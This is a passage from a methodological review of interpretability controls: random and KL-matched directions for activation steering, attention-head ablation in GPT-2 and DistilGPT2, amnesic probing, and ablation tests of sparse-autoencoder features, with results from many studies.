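The same weakness affects the social behaviours in Siu and colleagues' study. Earlier work had found an average agreement of 0.71 between their judge and humans on these tests, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Siu and colleagues themselves measured 0.86 and 0.92 on two other tests. The scores are therefore less certain in the area with the most entanglement under refusal steering. Yang and colleagues rely on a validation from earlier work in which the judge's correlation with human raters was only 0.58, but the human raters' correlation with one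 another was no higher, at 0.57.

A fixed list of behaviours stops researchers from choosing their controls after seeing the results, but the share of pairs with a side effect then depends on what is on the list. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B towards minimal answers lowered initiative by 0.90 points, one of the strongest effects on that model. Ong and colleagues define a minimal answer as one restricted to what the user asked for, and initiative as going beyond the literal request, so this drop is nearly the intended change and hardly a side effect.

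They checked whether behaviours that almost never occur together account for more than their share of the significant effects, and found that they don't. That check doesn't cover behaviours that overlap, such as "initiative", which includes suggesting next steps, and "follow-up completeness", which means telling the user what to do next. A list with more near-synonyms would show more side effects for the same intervention.

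A list of behaviours and prompts can also omit the cases that matter most. None of the 67 behaviours measures whether the model's factual answers are correct, so steering could damage its knowledge without changing the matrix. The six prompt sets contain no adversarial prompts, on which Goyal and Daumé found most of the damage to refusal.

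## Random directions as a control for steering

The last two sections mostly compared a steered model with the same model unsteered. That comparison shows that steering changed the model's behavior, but adding any vector might have caused some of the change. The usual control is to add a random vector of the same length at the same layer. If the steering vector shifts the target behavior much more than the random one does, the effect depends on the vector's direction and not only on its length.

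### What beating a random vector shows

A random vector is almost always nearly perpendicular to the steering vector. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine similarity between a fixed direction and a random one averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. The activations of Qwen3-4B have 2,560 dimensions, so the standard deviation should be about 0.02. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) reports this value. A cosine of 0.1 would be five standard deviations from the average. Even a thousand random vectors therefore test only whether a direction unrelated to the steering vector would have worked as well. They can't rule out that a related direction would have, such as one for another feature that the training examples happen to share.

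In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built steering directions from multiple-choice questions about social norms in which A always stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". After they subtracted the effect of random vectors of equal length, steering still favoured the target answer by 4.63 on a scale of log-probabilities. They then changed which letter stood for which label and reused the same vectors. In all five new arrangements, the effect followed the old letters more than the labels. In one of them, steering favoured the old letter by 3.07 and moved the model away from the intended label by 0.97. The vectors had largely picked up "choose C" rather than "choose expected", which the random control did not reveal. On another dataset of social judgements, the effect followed the labels.

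Vectors of equal length can also disturb a model by different amounts. Gao and colleagues split their vectors into two perpendicular parts, one of them made up of the few directions that most affect the choice of letter. That part was only about 39% as long as the whole vector but kept 96.3% of the effect on the old letters. The other part was about 92% as long and kept 1.0%. Most random vectors probably resemble the second part, so a random vector disturbs the model much less than a real one of the same length.

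### Matching by KL divergence

In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) match directions by how much each one changes the model's predictions. They take prompts unrelated to the target behaviour and measure the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered predictions over 16 tokens. They then rescale each vector, real or random, until its average KL divergence is between 0.09 and 0.11. They do this without using the test questions for the behaviour, so the scaling can't favour the real direction.

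A local approximation, which holds for small interventions, shows why this differs from matching by length. Let v be a direction, c the strength of steering and g the gradient of the behaviour score, meaning the direction in which the score rises fastest. F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the model's predictions react to a small step in each direction. Then

```
KL ≈ ½ c² (vᵀ F v)

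change in score ≈ c (v · g) ≈ √(2 KL) × (v · g) / √(vᵀ F v)
```

Suppose a vector of length 1 gives a KL divergence of 0.4 along the real direction and 0.1 along a random one. KL divergence grows with the square of the vector's length, so the random vector has to be twice as long to match. At equal length, it would be too weak a control. With the KL divergence matched, the comparison measures how much each direction changes the behaviour for the same disturbance to the model's predictions on neutral text.

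The match depends on the neutral prompts and on the 16-token limit. Two vectors that disturb neutral text equally could still disturb the test questions by different amounts.

### Three families of control direction

Luo and colleagues tested a difference-in-means direction against sycophancy on 128 questions, at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. They compared it with 320 random directions from each of three families:

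- Isotropic directions are random in every dimension, like the usual control.
- Subspace directions are random mixtures of the eight directions along which the model's activations vary most.
- Sign-randomised directions use the same pairs of examples as the real direction. A coin flip for each pair decides which example counts as positive, and the researchers then average the differences as usual.

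The real direction raised the score, the difference between two answers' logits, by 4.23 on average. Luo and colleagues had set a threshold of p < 0.01 in advance.

| | Isotropic | Subspace | Sign-randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect at the 95th percentile | 2.35 | 3.84 | 4.12 |
| Draws that beat the real direction | 0 of 320 | 0 of 320 | 4 of 320 |
| Adjusted p | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| Draws with cosine above 0.5 | 0% | 7.8% | 25.3% |

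The real direction's mean effect passed against the first two families but narrowly failed against the third, where four draws exceeded it and two would have counted as a pass. The full test also required good results on the questions where steering worked worst. The real direction failed this requirement against all three families, so the overall verdict was negative. Luo and colleagues don't know how sensitive the requirement is, and they treat the verdict as a failure to establish specificity, not as evidence against it.

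### Overlap with the real direction

It seems odd that coin flips should produce vectors so similar to the real one. On average the flipped differences do cancel out, but any single draw leaves a small remainder, which the researchers then scale up to the required strength. If the pairs all differ along much the same line, the remainder tends to lie along that line too, pointing either forwards or backwards. Luo and colleagues show that the standard deviation of the cosine is roughly

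```
A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)
```

where dᵢ is the difference in activations for pair i, u is the real direction at length one, and rms is the root mean square over pairs. Here A was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation was 0.58. The number of pairs cancels out of the formula, so collecting more of them wouldn't reduce the overlap. In simulations with three sets of pairs, each at seven layers, between 15% and 48% of draws had a cosine of at least 0.5. All three sets came from Qwen models.

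The overlap doesn't invalidate the p-value of 0.016, which rests on exchangeability. This is the assumption that if the labels carried no information, either example in a pair could equally well have been the positive one, and it can hold however closely the draws resemble the real direction. But the overlap does limit what the failure means. All four draws that beat the real direction had cosines with it between 0.80 and 0.93, so they were nearly copies of it, and their slightly better results are not evidence that an unrelated direction would do as well.

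Exchangeability is doubtful here for a different reason. In the examples used to build the direction, the wanted answer always began with "No" and the unwanted one with "Yes", so the experiment can't separate resistance to sycophancy from a preference for the word "No". Similarly, Gao and colleagues' original questions couldn't separate "expected" from C.

Pooling all 960 draws shows how the effect changes with the cosine:

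| Average cosine with the real direction | Effect, as a share of the real direction's |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

At a cosine of 0.30, only 9% of a vector's squared length lies along the real direction, yet such vectors had nearly three quarters of its effect. Beating isotropic directions is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found the right direction, because many different directions would also beat them. The three families differ in more than their cosines, so the table doesn't prove that the cosine causes the differences in effect.

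Isotropic directions alone averaged 26.5% of the real effect. Under the local approximation, they should average about zero, because a random direction is as likely to point down the gradient as up it. Disturbance by itself seems to push this model towards the wanted answer. It probably explains little of the real direction's effect, though, because reversing that direction changed the score by −3.90, close in size to the +4.23 change from the original direction.

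### Positive controls for the test

Luo and colleagues used a switch from English to French as a positive control, to check that an intervention could pass such a strict test. They used 512 items and 999 draws per family. The switch passed the full test on both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Steering against toxic language, a subtler comparison, passed on DeepSeek but failed on Qwen. None of the three passes held in a sensitivity analysis that allowed a slight departure from exchangeability.

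Switching languages is a very obvious effect of steering, so Luo and colleagues also ran a subtler check. They built artificial directions with a known cosine to the gradient of the sycophancy score. A direction with a cosine of 0.20 exceeded the 95th percentile of all three families, but one with a cosine of 0.15 did not. The real direction's cosine was 0.154. This suggests that the comparison with all three families could easily miss an effect of the size under study, although the check used only 100 draws per family and a looser rule.

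Control directions also can't show whether steering has corrected the model's errors or just made it disagree with the user. To distinguish the two, Luo and colleagues used a control population. They wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one from a user who had the fact wrong and one from a user who had it right. They tested two models with two scoring methods, and in all four cases steering raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong. In three of the four, it also lowered that score when the user was right, so the steered model seems to have opposed whatever the user said.

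### Why random directions look harmless in some studies

Studies differ on how much effect random directions have, and most of the disagreement seems to come from differences in steering strength and scoring. In the matrix of 67 behaviours, random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points. Those scores were slopes over steering strengths from negative to positive, so a disturbance that lowered the measured behaviour equally at both ends would have cancelled out.

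Itai and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B to withhold answers more or less often when a question was ambiguous, concerned something invented, or asked for something harmful. Their steering directions changed how often the model abstained, while random directions of the same length produced no clear systematic change. However, they only recorded whether the model abstained in each reply, which can miss smaller shifts in its tendency to answer. The unsteered model also already refused every harmful request, so steering could not increase refusals there. They generated replies once for the random control and three times for the main experiment. Their real directions weren't very specific, since steering for one kind of abstention also changed the other two.

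Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, found a clear effect at high steering strength. They steered OLMo-3.1-32B towards or away from "social" events, which change the relationships between characters, and generated 100 stories per condition. Their control was one random direction perpendicular to the social direction. The table shows how the share of social events changed with the random direction, compared with no steering.

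| Strength | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change (percentage points) | +1.6 | −1.9 | −2.8 | −3.1 | −6.6 | −7.8 |

At strength 16, the effect of the random direction was −6.58 points (95% confidence interval −11.16 to −1.92), even though none of the 100 random-direction stories at that strength counted as degenerate. A researcher who had tested only up to strength 2 could reasonably have called the random direction harmless.

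Using the random direction as the baseline also changes which way of steering looks stronger. At strength 16, steering away from social events had a larger effect than steering towards them when compared with no steering (−24.4 points against +17.1), but a smaller effect when compared with the random direction (−17.8 against +23.7). The random direction itself made the stories less social, and testing only one is not enough to tell whether disturbance in general does this or whether this direction happened to.

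Random directions can also weaken refusal, so disturbance alone may account for some of the safety that models lost in the over-refusal experiments.

The decision threshold mattered most in a study of chest X-rays. In *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models*, Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026) steered three models that answer whether an X-ray shows pneumonia. They scored the models' preference for "yes" over "no" and counted any score above 0.5 as a pneumonia diagnosis. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of pneumonia cases found with the share of pneumonia diagnoses that were right. For each real steering vector, they tested 20 random vectors at the same layer and strength.

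At the 0.5 threshold, random vectors often changed F1 a great deal. For the model CheXOne, the effects of all three real vectors fell within or near the range of the random ones. The mix of test images helps explain this. Because 390 of the 624 were labelled pneumonia, a model that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 0.77. Another model, MedGemma, scored only 0.58 without steering, so any vector that pushed it towards "yes" could raise its F1 considerably without making it better at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

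At the original threshold, steering MedGemma with a vector built from statements about pneumonia appeared to raise F1 from 0.58 to 0.87, and it outperformed the random vectors. Farina and colleagues then used separate images to choose a new threshold for each condition. With these thresholds, F1 was 0.891 without steering and 0.885 with the pneumonia vector. The vector did affect the scores, but a change of threshold could produce most of the same effect.

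Only the third model, NV-Reason, clearly improved after recalibration, from 0.769 to 0.862 with the same kind of vector and to 0.873 with one built from images. Its starting score was no better than it would have got by always answering "yes". The comparison with random vectors used the old threshold, so it doesn't show whether a random vector could have produced a similar gain. It also favoured the real vectors, because the researchers chose the best of 45 combinations of layer and strength for each real vector, then used the same setting for the random ones.

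### Controls that match only on paper

When researchers add a vector, its length is at least the size of the change they make to the activations. This isn't true when they erase a direction. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what had actually caused the answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In the three main models, this cue raised the rate of giving that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Eftekharizadeh found a direction that encoded which option the cue named and erased it from the activations before the model explained itself:

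```
h* = h − (h · v) v
```

Erasing a direction v of length one from an activation vector h changes h by |h · v|, which depends on how much of the activation lies along v. The changes could therefore differ in size even though the real and control directions all had length one, came from the same layer and went through the same operation. One control was a random direction sampled to match how activations normally vary. Such directions tend to point where activations are large, so erasing them removes more of the activation.

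On Llama-3.2-3B, the changes made with the random-direction control were about 1.9 times as large as those made with the real direction. The real direction still had the larger effect in all three runs, so the mismatch probably didn't create that difference and may have made it look smaller. The real direction's effect was tiny, at 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue. A second control, a direction fitted to shuffled labels, matched the size of the real changes much more closely, at 0.83 to 1.04 times. It reproduced 61–76% of the effect, so the effect was less specific to the real direction than the random control alone would have suggested.

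On the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the mismatch was reversed. When the experiment replaced the component along v instead of erasing it, the change was about three times as large for the real direction as for one control and twelve times as large as for the other. This was the only intervention that met the paper's criterion for specificity, but Eftekharizadeh concludes that the imbalance rules out a clean causal interpretation.

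## Switching off attention heads in GPT-2

Researchers can also remove a whole component of a model, often an attention head, instead of a direction. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a head computes a vector for each token, takes a weighted average of these vectors, and multiplies the average by an output matrix. The layer then adds the product to the activations at the current position. The small version of GPT-2 has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

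The simplest way to ablate a head is to set its contribution to zero. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) did this to a translation model, one head at a time. In one part of the model, removing a head made a statistically significant difference for only 8 of 96 heads, and in four of those cases the translations improved. Heads that mattered on one test set also tended to matter on another with a different kind of text. Some heads may therefore be important for almost anything the model does, so worse performance on one task after removing a head is weak evidence that the head specialises in that task.

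### Random removals in amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) had already used random removals as a control in *Amnesic Probing*, which tested whether the language model BERT uses grammatical information to predict words. They trained classifiers to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from BERT's activations. They then removed the directions the classifiers relied on, repeating this until no classifier did much better than always guessing the most common label. As the control, they removed the same number of random directions. If this damaged BERT's word predictions as much, they concluded there was no evidence that BERT used the property.

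In the original study, the targeted removal did more damage for all three properties below. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and got the opposite result for two of them. They also tried mean projection, which removes one direction per category, based on the average activations for that category and for the rest. The table shows the percentage of the time BERT still predicted the right word. Without any removal, it was 94.1%.

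| Property | Method | Directions removed | After targeted removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | Repeated classifiers | 779 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech (45 types) | Repeated classifiers | 765 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Part of speech (12 types) | Repeated classifiers | 240 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
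| | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9 | 94.1 |

The number of directions probably explains the two failures. BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so removing 779 random directions erases everything. The directions found by successive classifiers can overlap, so removing the same number of those may leave part of the activations intact. The two removals therefore destroyed different amounts of the activations, even though they used the same number of directions. With mean projection, the random removal was almost harmless and the targeted one still did damage, which is much better evidence that BERT uses the property.

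### Choosing five heads and testing them

Huang applied similar controls to heads in GPT-2. In the copying task, the model reads four random words and a full stop, then the first three words again, and should continue with the fourth. For example, after "river chair apple stone. river chair apple" it should predict "stone". The control task was adding two numbers from 1 to 20. Each task had 200 examples.

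The procedure had four steps:

1. Split the copying examples into a discovery half and a held-out half.
2. Zero each of the 144 heads in turn and measure how much the log-probability of the right word falls on the discovery half. Choose the five heads with the largest losses.
3. Measure the losses for those five heads on the held-out half.
4. Compare their average loss with the averages for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 layer-matched sets.

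Three of the chosen heads were in the first layer, one was in the second and one was in the last. Each layer-matched set had the same number of heads from each of these layers, but excluded the chosen heads. Matching by layer matters because every later layer receives what the early heads add, so switching off an early head could do more damage than switching off a late one, regardless of what either head does.

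| Heads | Average loss on held-out copying (nats) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 |
| Random | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Layer-matched | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

The range for the chosen heads is a 95% confidence interval, while the range for the controls covers the middle 90% of the sets. The p-value was 0.001 against both controls, the lowest possible with 1,000 draws.

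Huang zeroed the heads one at a time, so 0.412 is the average of five separate losses, not the effect of removing all five heads together. Huang built the control sets the same way, by averaging losses already measured for single heads. Drawing 1,000 sets therefore took almost no extra compute, but this method can't show how heads interact.

The chosen heads were also almost certain to pass this test. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on both halves of the data (a rank correlation of 0.974), so the heads whose removal did the most damage on one half were bound to do more damage than typical heads on the other. Passing shows that some heads reliably matter more than others for this task, but it doesn't show much about what they do. A harder test would be to remove five heads chosen for their effect on a third task and check whether this hurts copying just as much.

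Random sets are more informative when they could plausibly match or beat the chosen set. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text. Earlier researchers had identified such heads by how strongly they attended to the relevant part of an image. Kadir and Sonntag first forced each set to attend to one region and measured how far the model's answer followed. No chosen set did significantly better than its layer-matched random sets. Scores for the random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, so a researcher who drew only one could have reached almost any conclusion. Two earlier papers on such heads had each used only one random set.

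The result was different when Kadir and Sonntag stopped the heads from attending to the image at all. Two of the twelve chosen sets lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.12, while 250 layer-matched sets had almost no effect on average. Sets picked to cause general damage, including whole layers and random sets of up to 400 heads, scored at most 0.025.

### The cost to arithmetic

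The arithmetic task tests whether the chosen heads in GPT-2 matter specifically for copying. For these heads, Huang reports a loss of 0.412 on copying and a difference of 0.139 between the two tasks, which implies a loss of 0.273 on arithmetic. Huang also ran the procedure on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2 with 72 heads.

| Model | Heads | Loss on copying | Loss on arithmetic | Difference |
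|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | chosen | 0.412 | 0.273 | 0.139 |
| | random | 0.029 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| DistilGPT2 | chosen | 0.586 | 0.094 | 0.492 |
| | random | 0.080 | 0.057 | 0.023 |

Switching off the chosen heads in GPT-2 harmed arithmetic about 15 times as much as switching off random heads did. That would be strange if the chosen heads' function were copying, and they seem more likely to do something that many kinds of prediction depend on. Their difference of 0.139 also lies within the middle 90% of differences for the random sets, from −0.130 to 0.163 (p = 0.078).

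Huang then repeated the procedure with 500 examples per task, having committed in advance to reporting the result. Switching off the chosen heads again had a larger effect on copying than either control, but the difference between the tasks fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). The large loss on copying, despite its very low p-value, is therefore not evidence that the heads have a special role in copying, though this result doesn't rule out such a role.

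In DistilGPT2, switching off the chosen heads impaired copying about six times as much as arithmetic, and none of the 1,000 random sets of heads produced as large a difference (p = 0.001). The claim of specificity holds in this model, at least against this one control task. A researcher who ran only the random-head test on copying would have found p = 0.001 in both models and missed the difference between them.

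GPT-2 has heads that specialise in copying, but Huang's procedure did not select them. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) lists five, all in layers 5 to 7 (counting from 0). Researchers already knew from earlier work how to recognise these heads by their behaviour. Wang tested copying with a longer sequence of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and measured how much better the model predicted the repeat than the first pass. Ablating the five heads together removed 60.8% of this advantage. Ablating a group of 30 heads that included them removed 94.7%, compared with a median of 1.9% for five random groups with the same number of heads in each layer.

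Huang's procedure may miss these heads partly because they can replace one another. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found "backup" heads in GPT-2 that take over part of a different task when the usual heads are removed. Zeroing one head at a time tends to pick out heads that no other head can replace, and some of those probably serve many tasks. The two studies also used different copying tasks and different kinds of ablation, so redundancy may not be the whole explanation.

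### Zeroing the wrong numbers

Huang began by auditing an existing program for head ablation and found that it didn't remove individual heads. In GPT-2, each head produces 64 numbers at each position. The layer puts the 12 sets side by side, making 768 numbers, and multiplies them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as giving each head its own block of the matrix and adding up the results:

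```
output = W₁r₁ + W₂r₂ + … + W₁₂r₁₂
```

where r₁ is the set of 64 numbers from the first head and W₁ is its block. The output also has 768 numbers, so it is easy to assume that the first 64 belong to the first head. In fact each of them is a mixture of all 12 heads. The program zeroed 64 numbers after this mixing instead of before it.

To illustrate the distinction, suppose a layer has two heads that produce the numbers 3 and 5, and an output matrix that turns these into their sum and their difference.

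| Ablation | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 + 5 = 8 | 3 − 5 = −2 |
| First head zeroed before mixing | 0 + 5 = 5 | 0 − 5 = −5 |
| First output zeroed after mixing | 0 | −2 |

The faulty version in the last row removes part of what both heads contribute and leaves the rest of the first head's contribution in place.

On the copying task, the effects of the faulty and correct ablations were almost uncorrelated across the 144 heads (r = 0.057), and the two methods shared none of their top five heads. The same happened in DistilGPT2 (r = 0.001).

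A random-head control would not necessarily reveal the mistake. If some slices of the mixed output reliably matter more than others, zeroing the five most damaging slices will do more damage than zeroing random slices, just as it would with heads. The researcher would then have a replicated result about slices rather than heads. The code itself therefore needs checking. Huang's tests confirm that the ablation zeroes one head's numbers before the mixing, leaves every other head's numbers unchanged, and has no lasting effect once it is switched off.

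### Floors and ceilings

The choice of score can also hide damage. GPT-2's accuracy on arithmetic was already 0%, so only log-probability could show any damage from removing the heads.

The copying task was near the opposite limit, with 99.5% of answers correct. Accuracy falls only when the correct word is no longer the one the model rates most probable. The average log-probability of −0.83 corresponds to a typical probability of about 44%. A loss of 0.412 nats reduces this to 29%, which may still be higher than the probability of any other word. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend continuous scores for this reason. Most components make only a small contribution, which doesn't affect accuracy unless it changes which word is most probable.

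Huang's use of log-probability makes the effect on arithmetic measurable, but the effect is still hard to interpret. The average log-probability on arithmetic was −7.44, which is a typical probability of about 0.06%. Ablating one of the chosen heads lowers that to about 0.045%. The model couldn't do the sums in the first place, so the ablation didn't remove a skill. It only changed how the model distributes probability among answers it would rarely give. That is a sign of general disturbance, but a task that GPT-2 performs about as well as copying would make a better control. The researcher could then tell whether removing the heads damages another ability, and compare the two losses from similar starting points.

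### Why zero is an unusual value

Setting a head's output to zero creates activations that did not occur in training. Later layers may rely on the head's average output as a constant, so zeroing removes that constant along with any information the head carries about the text. Wang, Variengien and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, and instead replaced each head's output with an average over similar sentences. The other Wang paper also used averages.

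Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways an ablation can harm a model's performance. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which can give later layers false information or put them in a state that training did not prepare them for. To minimize spoofing, they search for the constant replacement value that reduces the model's performance least.

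The comparison used GPT-2 and sentences that mention two people and then describe one of them giving something away. The model has to name the other person as the recipient. For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage to task performance as replacing it with zero, and 33.0% as much as replacing it with its average. Most of the damage from zeroing a typical component was therefore avoidable, even though the best constant also carries no information about the sentence.

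That percentage may not apply to Huang's five heads, which were tested on a different task. But if spoofing accounts for much of the effect of switching them off, it could also explain why doing so hurts arithmetic. The random-head control only partly corrects for this, because setting a head's output to zero is a more drastic change when that output is usually large, and choosing the most damaging heads would tend to select such heads. Huang acknowledges the problem but did not try another replacement value. Repeating both tasks with the heads' outputs replaced by their averages would take fairly little compute. If the loss on arithmetic largely disappeared and the loss on copying remained, the heads would look much more specific to copying.

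## Removing features found by sparse autoencoders

An attention head may do several jobs at once, which makes it hard to say what removing it should leave unchanged. Many researchers therefore look for smaller units by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into parts called features.

### From activations to labelled features

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation vector h by a sum:

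```
h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ + constant
```

Each d is one feature's fixed direction, and each a measures how strongly that feature fires on the current token. An encoder computes the strengths from h, and a decoder stores the directions. Training brings the sum close to h while keeping most of the strengths at zero. The theory is that a model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if it uses only a few of them at a time. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained sets of 73,728 features, called dictionaries, on activations with only 2,304 dimensions. In the main comparison, about 160 features fired on each token.

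The features come without labels. To label one, Korznikov and colleagues gave a language model up to 15 of the passages on which the feature fired most strongly and asked for a short description. A second model used the description to predict which of 100 other passages would make the feature fire. The label's score is the accuracy of these predictions.

A high score shows that the label describes when the feature fires, but the model may not use the feature for anything related to the label. Ablation tests this by subtracting the feature's contribution:

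```
h* = h − a d
```

If a feature's label is right, removing the feature should make the model worse at predicting the labelled concept and leave it about as good at predicting everything else. Text involving the concept is the target population, and the rest of the text is the control population.

### Null features and activity-matched features

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* applied this test to four dictionaries, for two layers in each of two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. Its labels are single tokens. For each feature, the study found the token whose share of next tokens rises most when the feature fires:

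```
enrichment = share of next tokens when the feature fires / share of all next tokens
```

The study accepted a label if the enrichment was above 4. To check this rule, it made four null features that should not get a label for each dictionary: a random direction, a real feature's direction with its coordinates shuffled, the original direction with noise added, and a feature that almost never fires. The rule rejected all 16 null features.

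The null features were easy to reject, because none had an enrichment score above 1.2. They included noisy copies of features that had themselves scored between 137 and 187. One reason for the low scores may be that most null features fired whenever the activations pointed even slightly in their direction, while a real feature fired only when it was among the 32 strongest. Enrichment cannot exceed one divided by the share of tokens on which a feature fires, so a null feature that fires on half of all tokens cannot score above 2.

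The study then ablated the 150 most enriched features from each dictionary. It measured specificity as

```
S = (extra loss on the concept − extra loss elsewhere) / standard error
```

where the standard error reflects how much the difference varies between passages. Suppose that subtracting a feature labelled "London" raises the loss by 0.30 nats where "London" comes next and by 0.02 elsewhere, with a standard error of 0.10. S is then 2.8. The study counted a label as supported if S was above 1.96 and the loss on the concept had risen.

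The study could not test 195 of the 600 features, nearly all because their token was too rare in the text set aside for ablation. For 118 of the 195, the token was the "send" in "Townsend", which came from a single article. For each of the other 405 features, the study picked three features from the same dictionary that fired about as often and as strongly but had different labels. It subtracted these activity-matched features too and measured the effect on the original feature's concept.

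Ablation supported 45% of the enriched features and 0.5% of the matched ones, a difference with a 95% confidence interval of 29 to 58 percentage points. The labels therefore carry some information about what the features do. But more than half of the features that passed the labelling test failed the ablation test, even though no null feature had passed the labelling test.

The 0.5% figure is not very impressive, because the matched features were almost certain to fail. Subtracting a feature changes nothing on tokens where it is inactive, and a feature with a different label will probably be inactive on most tokens where the concept comes next. In an earlier run, the study erased each feature's whole direction, which changes the activations even where the feature is inactive, and 7% of the matched features passed. Other details also differed between the runs, so this comparison is only suggestive.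 A better control would subtract a random vector of the same length on the same tokens as the real feature.

The control population is also distant from the target, because "elsewhere" means all other text. A feature that helps predict place names in general could be mistaken for a "London" feature. Measuring the loss on "Paris" and "Berlin" would give a closer control.

### When a failed ablation means little

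A label can fail this test because the label is wrong or because the test missed a real effect. To tell these apart, the study used the positive control from the first section, which ablates the direction in which the token's logit rises fastest for each concept. In the table, "wrong sign" means that the ablation damaged the concept less than the other text.

| Model and layer | Enriched features supported | Positive control detected | Positive control had the wrong sign |
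|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 24% | 79% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 42% | 7% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 58% | 55% | 19% |

At layer 8 of Pythia-410M, a failed ablation is almost no evidence about whether a feature's label is right, because the positive control, which ablates the direction in which the logit rises fastest, usually failed too. The problem may be the control rather than the test, since 42% of the enriched features passed at this layer. A small push along the control direction would raise the logit, but the activations may already point the opposite way, in which case removing that component would improve the prediction. Whatever the cause, the control can't show how many real effects the test misses at this layer.

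Failures are more informative in Pythia-160M, where the control worked. Across the two layers tested, the test detected 90% of the known effects but supported only 40% of the enriched features. About 90% of those features should have passed if every label were right and every effect were as large as the control's. But correctly labeled features could have smaller effects, which the test often misses.

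A feature can also fail the ablation test because other features carry the same information, much as backup heads can replace an ablated head. So the study also activated each feature where it is normally inactive and checked whether the model got better at predicting the concept. Of all the features, 65% passed this test, including 100 of the 222 that had failed the ablation test, and 30% failed both. The study did not run this test on matched features, so it is unclear how many unrelated features would have passed.

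*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes another way that removing a correct feature can fail. In toy models with known features, a decoder direction can match a true feature while the encoder almost never activates it, so subtracting that feature has no effect.

### Which token to measure

The Pythia study averaged losses over every suitable token. Researchers more often measure a feature's effect at the token where it activates most strongly, and papers rarely report that choice. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, shows that this method makes dictionaries hard to compare, because nearly the same feature can activate most strongly on different tokens in two dictionaries.

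Noël trained six dictionaries for each of two models. All six started from the same random values, so that feature 500 in one corresponded to feature 500 in the others, but they differed in settings such as the learning rate or the order of the training text. Noël measured the effect of ablating a feature as the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without it, then split the variance of these effects into parts. One part, shown below as disagreement, measures how much a feature's effect depends on which dictionary it comes from, after allowing for overall differences between dictionaries.

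| Model | Features with the same strongest token in two dictionaries | Disagreement, each dictionary's own tokens | Disagreement, shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13.9% | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.3% | 11.9% | 2.4% |

On Gemma-2-2B, choosing at random among the tokens where a feature fires would have produced agreement 3.5% of the time, so the observed agreement is better than chance but still rare. Most of the apparent disagreement between dictionaries came from measuring them at different places in the text. As the test text grew sixteenfold, agreement on Gemma-2-2B fell from 18.1% to 10.0%, presumably because there were more tokens to choose from.

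The last two columns cover only 93 and 53 features because a feature had to fire on the same tokens in all six dictionaries. The 0.0% means the disagreement was too small to distinguish from zero. When Noël chose the shared tokens by a different rule, disagreement stayed at 0.0% on Gemma-2-2B but was 6.3% on Gemma-3-1B, so part of the improvement on the smaller model depended on the rule.

Noël's dictionaries were trained on far less text than the ones companies release, but the mismatch also appears in released dictionaries. Among 15 pairs of Google's dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, matching features had the same strongest token only 30% to 48% of the time.

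Comparing features at the same tokens is fair, but it doesn't show which token reveals a feature's true effect. In an earlier analysis of Gemma-2-2B, differences between tokens for the same feature in the same dictionary made up 67% of the variance. A measurement at one token is therefore a poor summary of what a feature does, whether the feature is the target or a control.

### Dictionaries with random parts

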